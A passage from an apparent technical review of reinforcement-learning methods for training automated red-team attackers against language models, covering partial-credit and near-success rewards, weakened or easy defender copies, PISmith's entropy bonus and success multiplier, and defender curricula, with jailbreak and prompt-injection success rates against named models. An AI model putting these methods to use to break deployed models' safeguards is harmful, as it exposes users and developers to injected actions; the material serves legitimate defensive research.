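| CHASE (Markasserithodi and colleagues) | Nothing |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Faithfulness to the request, then the judge's choice between two refusals |
| AutoInject (Chen and colleagues) | The judge's comparison of the attack texts |

CHASE scores every refusal zero to prevent the attacker from exploiting partial compliance, and *Red-TTT* does the same with one of its graded scores. This keeps a judge from mistakenly giving credit for a polite refusal, but it also leaves the attacker with no reward signal once the defender refuses every attack, which is when training begins to stall.

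Markasserithodi and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their defender. It earned at least 0.55 for refusing a harmful request, with a bonus for a well-reasoned refusal, and 0 for complying. On attacks that reliably beat the untrained defender, nearly every sampled reply complied and scored 0. Because the reward didn't distinguish between degrees of compliance, the defender had almost nothing to learn from. GRPO still raised the refusal rate on those attacks from 0% to 48%. To raise it further, they trained the model to imitate the best refusals it had produced.

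In AdvGRPO, when A is the same for every attempt, differences in reward come only from the prompt score, P. If A is the same across the whole batch, the final rescaling brings P up to full size whatever its weight, and the attacker learns to write faithful, fluent prompts that follow its instructions. That can help a weak attacker get started, but none of those qualities depends on what the defender does. P can also reward the wrong behavior. In longer conversations, attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set P to zero whenever the text is laid out like an answer, with features such as headings and numbered lists.

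AutoInject compares attacks by how likely they are to work, which is more relevant than how well they are written. But until an attack succeeds, the signal depends on GPT-4o-mini's estimate of what would work against the defender. Those estimates also largely determine which attack is kept as the best so far, against which later ones are compared. If they are wrong about the defender's vulnerabilities, a run of identical refusals provides no information to correct them.

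Some applications have a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. If a blocked request and a refusal both score zero, an attacker gets no reward for learning to pass the filter. Liu, Kemik and colleagues therefore let an attack that passes the filter earn an intermediate score even if it fails its final objective. Whether a request passed the filter is a recorded fact, so this credit doesn't depend on a judge's estimate of how close a refusal came to success.

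## Rewarding attacks that nearly succeed

Two attacks can get the same refusal even though one came much closer to working. A *near-success bonus* rewards a failed attack based on evidence such as how likely the defender was to give a harmful answer, or how well the attack works on a less robust model. The bonus does not depend on the attack's wording or the defender's reply.

### The probability of an answer the defender didn't give

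A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among them. A defender that refuses has still assigned some probability to complying, and an attack that raises this probability has made progress. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, used it as the reward. Their attacker reads a harmful answer y* and writes a question x and an opening p for the defender's reply. It earns

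r = log P(y* | x, p)

where P is the probability that the defender, given x and p, would go on to write y*. The defender doesn't have to write anything. The training program feeds it y* and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens.

Suppose four attacks earn −120, −118, −121 and −110. All four probabilities are so small that the answer would never appear, so a success-or-failure judge would score all four as zero. But the last attack made the answer about 3,000 times as probable as the next best attack, and GRPO would give it an advantage of about +1.68. Two attacks almost never produce exactly the same probability, so nearly every group provides a training signal.

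To use this reward, developers need the defender's probability for any text they supply, and the attacker must be able to write the start of the defender's reply. Developers have that access to their own models, but commercial services rarely offer it. Du and colleagues therefore trained attackers against open models and then tried the attacks on commercial ones. An attacker trained against Llama 2 7B succeeded against GPT-4o 25.0% of the time with one attempt and 61.5% with ten, as judged by a GPT-4 model. Against Llama 2 7B itself, it reached 18.3% and 41.4% by a cruder keyword check, compared with 12.5% and 46.1% for the best version of AdvPrompter, an earlier attacker. AdvPrompter also doesn't write the start of the defender's reply, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the probability reward.

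The reward also measures only one wording of one answer, and it is a poor guide for prompt injection, which, as Chen and colleagues note, takes more than general compliance. Their AutoInject also uses token probabilities, but takes them from the judge that compares attacks, so the only other information it needs is whether each attack worked. Other later methods estimate how close an attack came to succeeding by trying it on a second model.

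### A weakened copy of the defender

AUTO-RT, the method of Liu and colleagues, tries each attack on the defender and on a copy of the defender that they have deliberately made less safe. Let R(D) be 1 if the attack gets a harmful reply from the defender and 0 otherwise, and let R(W) be the same for the weakened copy. The shaped reward is

R = R(W) + R(D)

Liu and colleagues found that most attacks that failed on the copy also failed on the defender, so they simplified the formula to three values: 0 if the attack fails on the copy, 1 if it breaks only the copy, and 2 if it breaks both. An attack that breaks only the defender now earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get from the plain sum, but this does little harm if such attacks are rare.

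AUTO-RT trains with PPO, but the effect of the bonus is easiest to see in GRPO's arithmetic. Here are three possible groups of eight attacks:

| What the eight attacks do | Rewards from the defender alone | Rewards with the copy | Advantages with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break the copy, none breaks the defender | Eight 0s | Three 1s, five 0s | +1.29 and −0.77 |
| One breaks both, six break only the copy, one breaks neither | One 1, seven 0s | One 2, six 1s, one 0 | +2, 0 and −2 |
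| All break the copy, none breaks the defender | Eight 0s | Eight 1s | All 0 |

In the first group, success-or-failure reward gives the attacker no training signal, while the bonus makes the three attacks that broke the copy more likely. In the second, breaking only the copy is common enough that it earns no advantage, so training reinforces the real success. In the third, the attacker reliably breaks the copy, so the signal has vanished again.

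The bonus therefore works best when the attacker breaks the copy sometimes but not always. If attacks break the defender 0.1% of the time, 0.8% of groups are informative without the copy. Adding a copy that attacks break 20% of the time raises that share to about 83%. If they break the copy 99% of the time, the share is below 9%.

Weakening the copy too far may also damage its ability to write sensible answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each defender on increasing amounts of harmful questions and answers, producing a series of progressively less safe copies. If this training only made the model less safe, an attack that worked on one copy would also work on every weaker one. When an attack works on one copy but fails on a weaker one, the training has probably begun to cause this damage.

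They turned this into a rule for selecting a copy, based on its *first inverse rate*. This is the share of attacks for which the copy is the first in the series that the attack breaks despite failing on a weaker one. They use the last copy before the rate jumps. In tests with six copies of each of six defenders, this choice produced the best attackers, and weakening the copy further brought no improvement.

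### How much the weakened copy helped

AUTO-RT has a second component, early termination. Before an attack reaches the defender, the program checks that its strategy is new and that the rewritten request still means the same thing. An attack that fails either check gets a penalty and no chance at the success reward. Liu and colleagues tested each component separately on 16 defenders. These are the success rates for five of them, with the averages for all 16:

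| Defender | PPO alone | With early termination | With the weakened copy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.50% | 0.62% | 8.20% | 13.50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.15% | 7.38% | 25.30% | 48.15% |
| R2D2 | 8.60% | 9.07% | 9.80% | 12.45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.55% | 15.00% | 14.60% | 15.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.85% | 44.80% | 44.70% | 44.80% |
| Average of 16 | 21.8% | 24.7% | 29.2% | 38.4% |

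Llama 2 7B Chat is the most relevant case, because the attacker had almost no successes to learn from. The weakened copy raised the attacker's success rate about sixteenfold, while early termination alone barely changed it. On average, the two components together gained 16.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 7.4 and 2.9 points. Early termination may make the bonus more useful by denying it to attacks that have drifted off topic.

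The result is less encouraging for R2D2, which was trained specifically to withstand attacks and so resembles a co-trained defender more closely than the others do. The weakened copy added only 1.2 points, and an untrained attacker given four examples to copy scored 27.18%, higher than any trained attacker.

The exact figures may not be reliable. For four of the 16 defenders, early termination alone and the full method have the same success rate to two decimal places, which would be unlikely in separate training runs. The published figures also don't include the spread across repeated runs. Each figure is an average over an attacker's 100 best strategies, chosen by their success on the test requests themselves, so all the figures overstate the attacker's success.

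Liu and colleagues also defended each model against the strategies found in the first round and then attacked it again, which is closer to what happens in co-training. They argue that the weakened copy is crucial at this stage. The copy helped the attacker find new weaknesses, raising the average success rate of the second attack from 16.0% to 38.3%, but early termination alone raised it by the same amount, and the two together reached 38.2%.

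Outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model to weaken it. To simulate this case, Liu and colleagues weakened two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters by putting examples in their input. The full method reached about 15% against each model, compared with about 5% for PPO alone.

### An easy defender and a hard one together

The easier model doesn't have to be a copy. RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trains one attacker on two different defenders at once, one robust and one undefended. A program checks whether each defender took the injected action with the right details. If R(D) is the result on the robust defender and R(E) the result on the easy one, the reward is

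R = α R(D) + (1 − α) R(E)

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. An attack that breaks both earns 1, one that breaks only the robust defender earns α, and one that breaks only the easy defender earns 1 − α. Wen and colleagues describe the reward as the fraction of defenders broken, which corresponds to α = ½. That is half of AUTO-RT's plain sum, and because GRPO ignores the scale of rewards, it would treat the two as the same.

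The attacker was trained on an easy and a robust defender together after two other approaches failed. Training only on a robust defender, such as a Llama model that SecAlign training had hardened against injections, left the reward near zero throughout. Training on an easy model first and then moving to GPT-4o also failed, because the attacker had specialised in what worked on the easy model. But midway through training on the easy model, some of its attacks worked on the hardened one. Training on both defenders from the start lets the attacker earn extra reward for those attacks before it specialises.

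The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an undefended copy of the same model served as the easy defender. Wen and colleagues trained on 310 injection tasks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with eight attacks per task and 40 passes through the tasks. That makes 99,200 attacks per run, each of which must go to both defenders. On 100 held-out tasks, the results were:

| Robust defender | Attacker trained on the easy defender only | Attacker trained on both |
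|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

For GPT-5, they added GPT-5-mini to the defenders in training. They claim at least 80% against every defender, but the figures in the last two rows are lower.

The full recipe also drops the KL penalty and requires a fixed output format, so the table alone doesn't show what the easy defender contributed. In a separate comparison against the hardened model, the attacker's reward stayed close to zero without the easy defender and became high with it. With a hard version of the joint reward, which has no intermediate values, the attacker learned more slowly and produced much weaker attacks.

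These rates are high partly because InjecAgent gives the defender only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where the defender can use every tool in its environment, RL-Hammer reached 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates are still close to the limit set by how often each model carried out the attacker's instruction when the user gave it directly, which was 63% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude.

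An attacker may also succeed only on tasks similar to those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on banking tasks against GPT-5-nano, then tested it on eight tasks from four areas. It succeeded on two, both from banking.

### Does breaking the easier model lead to breaking the harder one?

Rewarding an attacker for breaking an easier model assumes two things. The first is containment, meaning that any attack that breaks the harder model also breaks the easier one. The second is that an attacker that gets better at breaking the easier model also becomes more likely to break the harder one. Containment isn't enough by itself, because a model with no safety training would satisfy it by answering every harmful request. Every attack would then earn the same reward, and the attacker couldn't learn which ones were closer to breaking the harder model.

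Some of RL-Hammer's results contradict containment, the assumption that any attack that breaks the robust model also breaks the weaker one. The attacker trained on both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 broke GPT-5 on 72 of the 100 test tasks but GPT-5-mini on only 29, so on at least 43 tasks it broke only the stronger model. AUTO-RT's three-level reward, with GPT-5-mini as the copy, would have given no reward for those successes. Similarly, the attacker trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke Claude on 83 tasks and the undefended Llama model on 74. RL-Hammer still rewards such successes because it gives a reward of α when an attack breaks only the robust defender.

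The second assumption holds better for some pairs of models than others. A 100% success rate on the easy Llama model fell to 43% against the hardened model of the same family and to 0% against GPT-4o. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini had a 92% success rate against that model but 0% against GPT-5, so attacks may not transfer even between models from the same developer and product line. A weakened copy of the defender should be a better guide than an unrelated model, because it differs from the defender only in the extra training. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues compared these two kinds of easier model using the same defender.

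The second assumption doesn't have to hold throughout for joint training to work, but some of the attacks that break the easy defender must also break the robust one early enough for the attacker to learn from them. This happened with GPT-4o as the robust defender, even though an attacker trained only on the easy defender ended up with no success against it. A robust enough defender can still prevent this, as in later experiments where RL-Hammer never succeeded against two GPT-5.6 models.

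The probability reward assumes that making a harmful answer more probable will eventually make it probable enough to appear. But an attacker could raise the probability a millionfold and still get a refusal every time.

### When the attacker keeps collecting the easy reward

An attacker that never breaks the robust defender can still learn to break the easy one every time. Its training then stalls despite a respectable average reward, as can also happen with partial credit. Under RL-Hammer's reward with α = ½, that average is 0.5, the same as for an attacker that breaks both defenders half the time.

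*Heads of Security* (2026), which reran RL-Hammer to test a new defence, records the two success rates separately for its training runs, which shows the difference between them. A gap can also appear in a single task. In one case from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), 20 passes of RL-Hammer training produced an injection that worked on the undefended Llama model, but the attack on a version trained to resist injections still failed.

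Depending on α, the easy reward can also pull the attacker away from attacks that work on the robust defender. Suppose one style of attack breaks the easy defender 95% of the time and the robust one never, while another breaks them 40% and 10% of the time, respectively. With α = ½, the first style earns 0.475 on average and the second 0.25. The second earns more only if α is above about 0.85. But raising α doesn't help in a group where every attack fails on the robust defender, because the weight then cancels out.

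Wen and colleagues saw an attacker do something similar with a simpler bonus. When they rewarded correct formatting separately from success, the attacker quickly learned to format its output and neglected attacking, even when the bonus had a small weight. They then rewarded correct formatting only if the attack also succeeded. This fix can't work for a near-success bonus, which is meant to reward attacks that fail.

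Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, suggest that the undefended and defended models may give the attacker mismatched signals, which could explain why RL-Hammer did worse than their method. They don't test this separately, though the GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini results are consistent with it. Their method learned to attack Meta-SecAlign-8B without an easier defender, while standard GRPO's reward stayed near zero. Using an easier model is therefore not the only way to get an attacker started against that defender.

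An obvious precaution is to lower the bonus as real successes appear. AUTO-RT and RL-Hammer don't do this in their reward formulas, which keep the same weights throughout. AutoInject does lower the weight of its comparison bonus, and PISmith fades its exploration bonus in a way that would suit a near-success bonus too. If r̄ is the average success rate on the robust defender and τ is a chosen threshold, the weight would be

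w = w_max × (τ − r̄) / τ while r̄ is below τ, and 0 after that

With τ at 20%, the bonus would have its full weight when no attacks succeed, three quarters of that weight at a 5% success rate, and none at 20% or above. This would help an attacker that has found real successes but still earns more from easy ones.

Fading the bonus as r̄ rises wouldn't help an attacker that has found no successful attacks on the defender, because r̄ stays at zero and the bonus never fades. Ending the bonus after a fixed number of steps would stop the easy reward but leave that attacker with none at all. A more promising response is to replace the easier model with a slightly more robust one whenever the attacker breaks it reliably. This rewards further improvement, provided that each new model is similar enough to the last that some of the attacker's existing attacks still work.

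## Sustaining exploration and learning more from rare successes

PISmith, the prompt-injection method of Yin and colleagues, rewards only successful attacks, whereas partial credit and near-success bonuses also reward failed ones. It also changes how the attacker learns from its successes. They argue that a strong defender still lets a few attacks through, but standard GRPO learns little from them. The attacker copies its few successes until its attacks are nearly all alike, and then it stops finding new ones that work. Even if the attacks stay varied, the many failures outweigh the few successes in the update.

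### How copying a success ends the search

Researchers measure how varied a model's word choices are by its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token that could come next, and p is that token's probability. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 100% and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If the only possible tokens are two with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is about 0.5, using natural logarithms.

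Suppose one attack in a group breaks the defender. GRPO makes that whole attack more probable, including features that had nothing to do with its success. The next groups contain more attacks like it and fewer of other kinds. If some of these similar attacks succeed, training reinforces the same features again. Each round lowers the attacker's entropy, so it becomes less likely to try anything new. In this process, called *entropy collapse*, the attacks on a task eventually become so similar that they nearly all get the same result, and the advantages vanish.

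Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with standard GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model hardened against prompt injection. The attacker's mean reward stayed near zero while its entropy collapsed. With PISmith, the attacker kept exploring throughout training and its reward rose steadily.

The final success rates also fit this account. The attacker trained with standard GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. With ten attempts per test case, it succeeded at least once on 13% of cases. If the attempts were independent and every case were equally hard, a 5% success rate would give about 40% over ten attempts. Near-copies of one attack would produce this gap, but so would a few test cases that are much easier than the rest.

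Attacks can also become less varied when successes are plentiful. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) co-trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a small Phi-4 defender in three runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. It measured diversity by how much attacks on the same request differed in meaning. After 24 attacker updates, only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity remained, even though the attacks succeeded more and more often.

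The follow-up *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) investigated why the attacks became less diverse. In all 72 attacker updates from those runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so favouring them would tend to narrow the range of attacks. In the first three updates, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage, which is consistent with attackers copying rare successes. By the last three updates, those groups supplied only 2% to 8%, yet the range of attacks had continued to narrow.

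Narrowing also occurs when the defender isn't trained. In new runs, an attacker facing a fixed defender kept 50% of its original spread after 12 updates, while one trained alongside its defender kept 89%. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Co-training may therefore delay narrowing without preventing it. But each figure comes from one run, and the two attackers had already diverged before the first defender update, so the apparent delay could be chance.

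### A bonus for variety, with a cap

The usual remedy for entropy collapse is to reward entropy directly. GRPO's KL penalty already does this to some extent, because it splits into two parts:

KL(attacker ‖ reference) = −H(attacker) + H(attacker, reference)

Minimising the first part raises the attacker's entropy. The second, the cross-entropy, pulls the attacker towards text that the reference model would write. Yin and colleagues argue that this pull hinders an attacker, because the reference is a general-purpose model with no knowledge of effective attacks. PISmith therefore drops the second part and keeps the first, adding this term to the loss that training minimises:

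L = −β(r̄) × H while H is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The weight β depends on r̄, the mean reward in the current training step:

β(r̄) = 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 while r̄ is below 0.5, and 0.001 after that

Under success-or-failure reward, r̄ is the share of attacks that succeed. The bonus's weight is 0.01 when every attack fails, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed, and 0.001 when at least half succeed, so the bonus disappears only if the entropy reaches the cap.

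The entropy bonus is capped because it dominates the update when most groups contain no successes. Without a cap, it would keep flattening the attacker's token probabilities. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can reach a maximum of about 11.9, where the model picks tokens completely at random.

Text becomes incoherent long before that point. If each token has a 1% chance of being out of place, about 63% of 100-token attacks contain at least one such token. At 5%, more than 99% do. An incoherent injection can't direct the defender to do anything, so an attacker with an uncapped bonus becomes more varied but less likely to succeed. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) traces the instability to the size of the vocabulary. The bonus most strongly favors improbable tokens, and nearly the whole vocabulary is improbable at any point in a text.

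Work on reasoning models shows that a fixed weight for the entropy bonus is hard to choose. According to *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), small weights fail to prevent collapse, while a weight of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly and output length increase sharply. In *Magistral* (2025), entropy fell despite the bonus when a model trained on mathematics, but rose too much with the same weight when the training data also included code. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that no fixed weight can work throughout a run, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

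*Magistral* raised the upper clipping limit instead. The usual limit of 1.2 removes any incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth in one update, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A higher limit lets rare choices that worked become common sooner.

PISmith's cap has a precedent in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a bonus that applies only when entropy is at or below a target. PISmith also ties the bonus's weight to the attacker's reward. Yin and colleagues argue that a steady level of entropy suits a reasoning model, which must stay coherent on many kinds of problem. An attacker needs the most variety before it has found anything that works, and less afterwards.

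### Giving successes more weight

PISmith's other remedy is a multiplier on the advantages of successful attacks. Yin and colleagues reason that a success reveals a concrete weakness in the defender, while a failure rules out one attempt and offers little guidance on what to try next. The multiplier is

γ(r̄) = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 while r̄ is below 0.5, and 1 after that

where r̄ is now the success rate within the group. Failures keep their original advantages.

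If one attack in a group of ten succeeds, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Under standard GRPO, the success gets an advantage of +3.0 and each failure gets −0.33. The multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 4.2, which raises the success to +12.6. As successes become more common, the effect fades:

| Successes in a group of ten | Multiplier | Advantage of a success before | Advantage of a success after |
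|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | +3.0 | +12.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | +2.0 | +6.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The multiplier is about 4.5 for a lone success in the groups of 15 that PISmith uses. Its nominal maximum of 5 would apply only in a group with no successes, where there is nothing to multiply.

The claim that failures drown out successes needs qualifying, because GRPO's advantages always add up to zero. In the example, the nine failures together get −3.0, which balances the success's +3.0. The failures can still cancel much of the success's effect if the attacks share most of their wording, because the success makes the shared text more probable and the failures make it less probable.

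*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found evidence of such interference in reasoning models. In two models, the probability of correct answers rose significantly more when training used only those answers than when GRPO also penalized wrong ones. In a third model, some correct answers rose more in probability under GRPO, so negative updates aren't always harmful.

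With the multiplier, the example has +12.6 on one side and −3.0 on the other. The update now reinforces what the success shares with the rest of the group, as well as what sets it apart. This should help the attacker retain a rare success, but it could also make the attacker copy that success faster, so the multiplier alone might speed up the collapse that the entropy bonus is meant to prevent.

### What each remedy contributed

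Yin and colleagues tested the two remedies separately against Meta-SecAlign-8B. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen attacker on 100 question-answering examples, using 15,000 attacks in all, and measured its single-attempt success rate on 13 benchmarks:

| | Without the multiplier | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the entropy bonus | 5% | 9% |
| With the entropy bonus | 57% | 87% |

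The multiplier added four percentage points without the bonus and 30 with it. This supports the order of the diagnosis, since extra weight on successes helps little if the attacker stops finding them. The 57% result also shows that an attacker that keeps exploring can learn a good deal from ordinary GRPO advantages, so the loss of variety was the more serious of the two problems here.

However, the version with neither remedy kept the KL penalty, which PISmith removes. Part of the rise from 5% to 57% may therefore come from letting the attacker move further from its starting point. The ablation covers only one defender and gives one figure for each version.

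More varied training tasks helped too. When Yin and colleagues added 200 examples from two other benchmarks, the success rate rose from 87% to 99%. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, adding tasks from a second agent benchmark raised it from 24% to 52%. The first change also tripled the number of examples, so variety may not explain all of that gain.

A bonus for varied word choice may still leave an attacker with only one or two strategies. In Tava's co-trained run, attacks on the same request shared about as few three-word phrases at the end as at the start, but their spread in meaning almost halved. By the last few updates, 83% to 88% of all attacks began with the same four words. An attacker can therefore vary its wording while repeating the same idea, which a measure of wording would not detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried PISmith's bonus in AdvGRPO, but it improved diversity only slightly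 and was hard to tune. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

This matters for the defender because the attacks that disappear may still work. Late in the same run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The attacker had nearly stopped producing the others, so a defender trained on its output would get few examples of them.

### When every attack in a group fails

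Models that learn mathematics face the same problem when they get every attempt at a question wrong. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that in groups of 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the training checkpoints with a higher share of such questions tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.86). This doesn't show that the wasted groups caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would also fail more questions.

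The most direct response is to discard uninformative groups and sample more. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. This works well if such groups are common. At a success rate of 0.1%, though, a developer needs about 1,000 attacks to get one informative group of eight. Yin and colleagues rejected this approach because it would discard almost the whole batch when the defender is strong. Resampling makes each update more informative, but the developer still has to run every failed attack.

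Another option is to learn from the failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a method that compares each output with a constant instead of the group's mean. If the constant is 0.5, every failure scores below it, so the update makes all of them less probable. *Don't Waste Mistakes* proposes weighting failures by the model's confidence in them, so that the outputs in an all-failure group no longer all have the same weight.

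*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained only on incorrect answers could match the reasoning performance of models trained in the usual way. But the models trained on incorrect answers probably started with a fair chance of answering correctly, so suppressing wrong answers left more probability for right ones.

Training an attacker to avoid failing outputs raises its success rate by fewer percentage points when the defender is robust. Suppose training halves the total probability of failing outputs, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. A success rate of 20% rises to 33%, but a rate of 0.1% rises only to 0.2%. Removing 90% of the failing probability would raise those rates to 71% and 1%. A success rate of zero stays at zero however much failing probability training removes.

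The same paper tried adding stored outputs to the group, which can restore a contrast in reward if one of them is correct. For an attacker, this would require an attack already known to work on the defender.

PISmith's multiplier has no effect when every attack in a group fails, because there is no success to amplify. *Beyond Variance* (2026) derives the same limit for another method that amplifies rare successes. The entropy bonus still changes the attacker's weights, though in no particular direction, until entropy reaches the cap and the updates stop. The extra variety might produce a first success by luck, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge in *Climbing the Hill* that neither remedy guarantees one within a finite number of attempts.

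In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this limit by training a small Qwen model to find a path through a graph. The model never solved the hard version before training. They tried a variant of GRPO, two methods that score intermediate steps, and one that rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which encourages varied answers. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. On an easier version, where the model started at about 20%, it learned to solve the task with all four.

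The method that encourages variety often made the model repeat the same characters, and a stronger KL penalty prevented this but produced no successes. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried a more frequent signal, using stronger models to judge the intermediate steps. This gave 50% to 60% of steps a nonzero advantage, but the model never reached a correct answer. They had to write their own versions of several methods and tested only one small model on one artificial task, so other combinations might do better.

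Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs did work, with no change to the learning method. The choice of easier graphs mattered, because with two other sets the model learned shortcuts that solved only the easy cases. In red teaming, the difficulty depends largely on the defender, so the closest equivalent is to train the attacker against a less robust defender first.

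## Training against progressively harder defenders

The success of easier graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment suggests that an attacker with no successes should first train against a defender it can sometimes beat. It may then learn enough to beat a harder one occasionally, at which point success-or-failure reward can train it further. A sequence of increasingly robust defenders for one attacker is called a *defender curriculum*.

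*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a curriculum that progresses from easier to harder problems to a 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It also cites two methods from 2017. Graves and colleagues pick tasks according to the model's learning progress, while Florensa and colleagues propose reverse curriculum generation, in which the learner starts near the goal and its starting points gradually spread outwards. The informative-group formula also favours intermediate difficulty, since its value is highest when half of all attacks succeed.

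### Checking that the next stage can start

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues set a condition for a workable sequence. Let Λ be the probability that a group of K attacks is informative, averaged over the training tasks, when the attacker from one stage meets the defender of the next. They require

Λ ≥ τ at the start of every stage

where τ is a threshold above zero. Ordering the defenders from weak to robust doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker can beat one defender nearly every time and never beat the next.

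They don't calculate Λ or set a value for τ. Instead, they use a cheap test before each stage:

1. Freeze the attacker and run it against the candidate defenders on the training tasks.
2. Choose the most robust candidate against which its ASR is above zero. If the final defender qualifies, choose that one.
3. Train the attacker against the chosen defender.
4. Repeat until the attacker has trained against the final defender. If no candidate qualifies, the curriculum has failed.

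The test can also give a rough value for Λ. With ten attempts per task, ASR@10 is the share of groups of ten that contain a success, and subtracting the share in which all ten succeed leaves the share that are informative. A developer could sensibly require more than a nonzero result, because a success rate of 0.1% passes the test but leaves very few groups informative.

### Two GPT-5.6 models

Yin and colleagues tried this on AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark with 60 agent tasks and 560 test cases in three domains: GitHub, shopping and daily life. The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every stage used PISmith and the same training data, the 180 GitHub cases, so only the defender changed. The final defenders were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. In these results, ASR@1 is the share of single attacks that succeeded:

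| Defenders in training, in order | Tested against | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer also scored 0% against both models. About a year earlier, Wen and colleagues had used it to reach 72% against GPT-5 on a simpler benchmark.

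The most convincing comparison is between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano as the first defender. Both attackers went through two stages, so the number of stages can't explain why one reached 87.5% and the other 1.4%. The comparison on Terra is less convincing because the successful attacker had three stages and the unsuccessful one had two. The successful attacker also kept its earlier skill, doing slightly better against Luna after the Terra stage than before it.

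Each sequence has a single published result, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The overall rates also include the GitHub cases that the attacker trained on. On the other 380 cases, ASR@10 was about 85% against Luna after the Luna stage and 39% against Terra after the Terra stage. What the attacker learned therefore carried over to new kinds of task, though less so against the harder model.

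### What the attacker needs from the stage before

Before the Terra stage, Yin and colleagues ran both candidate attackers against Terra, ten times on each GitHub case. The attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times, though its true success rate could still be slightly above zero. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded about 34 times (1.9%).

Those successes came from only 11 of the 180 cases, which gives an ASR@10 of 6.1%. If they had been spread evenly, about 17% of groups of ten would have been informative, but the actual share was at most 6.1%. The attacker still learned from them, and after training against Terra, its ASR@10 on the same 180 cases was 58.3%. An intermediate defender therefore only has to prepare the attacker well enough to succeed a few times against the next one.

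The attacker with no recorded successes before its Terra stage finished that stage with a 0.9% success rate, so it probably found a few successes during training. A much longer run might have raised the rate further. The pre-stage test therefore indicates whether a stage will work within an ordinary training budget, but it can't rule out success with a larger one.

Among the stages that went ahead, pre-stage figures were published only for Terra. Yin and colleagues give the same explanation for why GPT-4o-mini failed as a first step, but their evidence is the low final result. They also compared the attacks that each attacker wrote for one test case. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini had learned an approach that robust models are trained to reject, while the one trained against GPT-5-nano had learned a different approach, which the later stages refined.

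One example can't establish the cause, but it suggests that a good intermediate defender needs to share some weaknesses with the next one. Its overall robustness may matter less, since a model can be harder to attack for reasons that don't apply to the next defender.

### Reusing the trained attacker

A curriculum for every new model would be expensive, so Yin and colleagues tested whether one trained attacker could serve for several. They took the attacker that had finished the Terra stage and ran it, without further training, against six defenders that it had never met:

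| Defender | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
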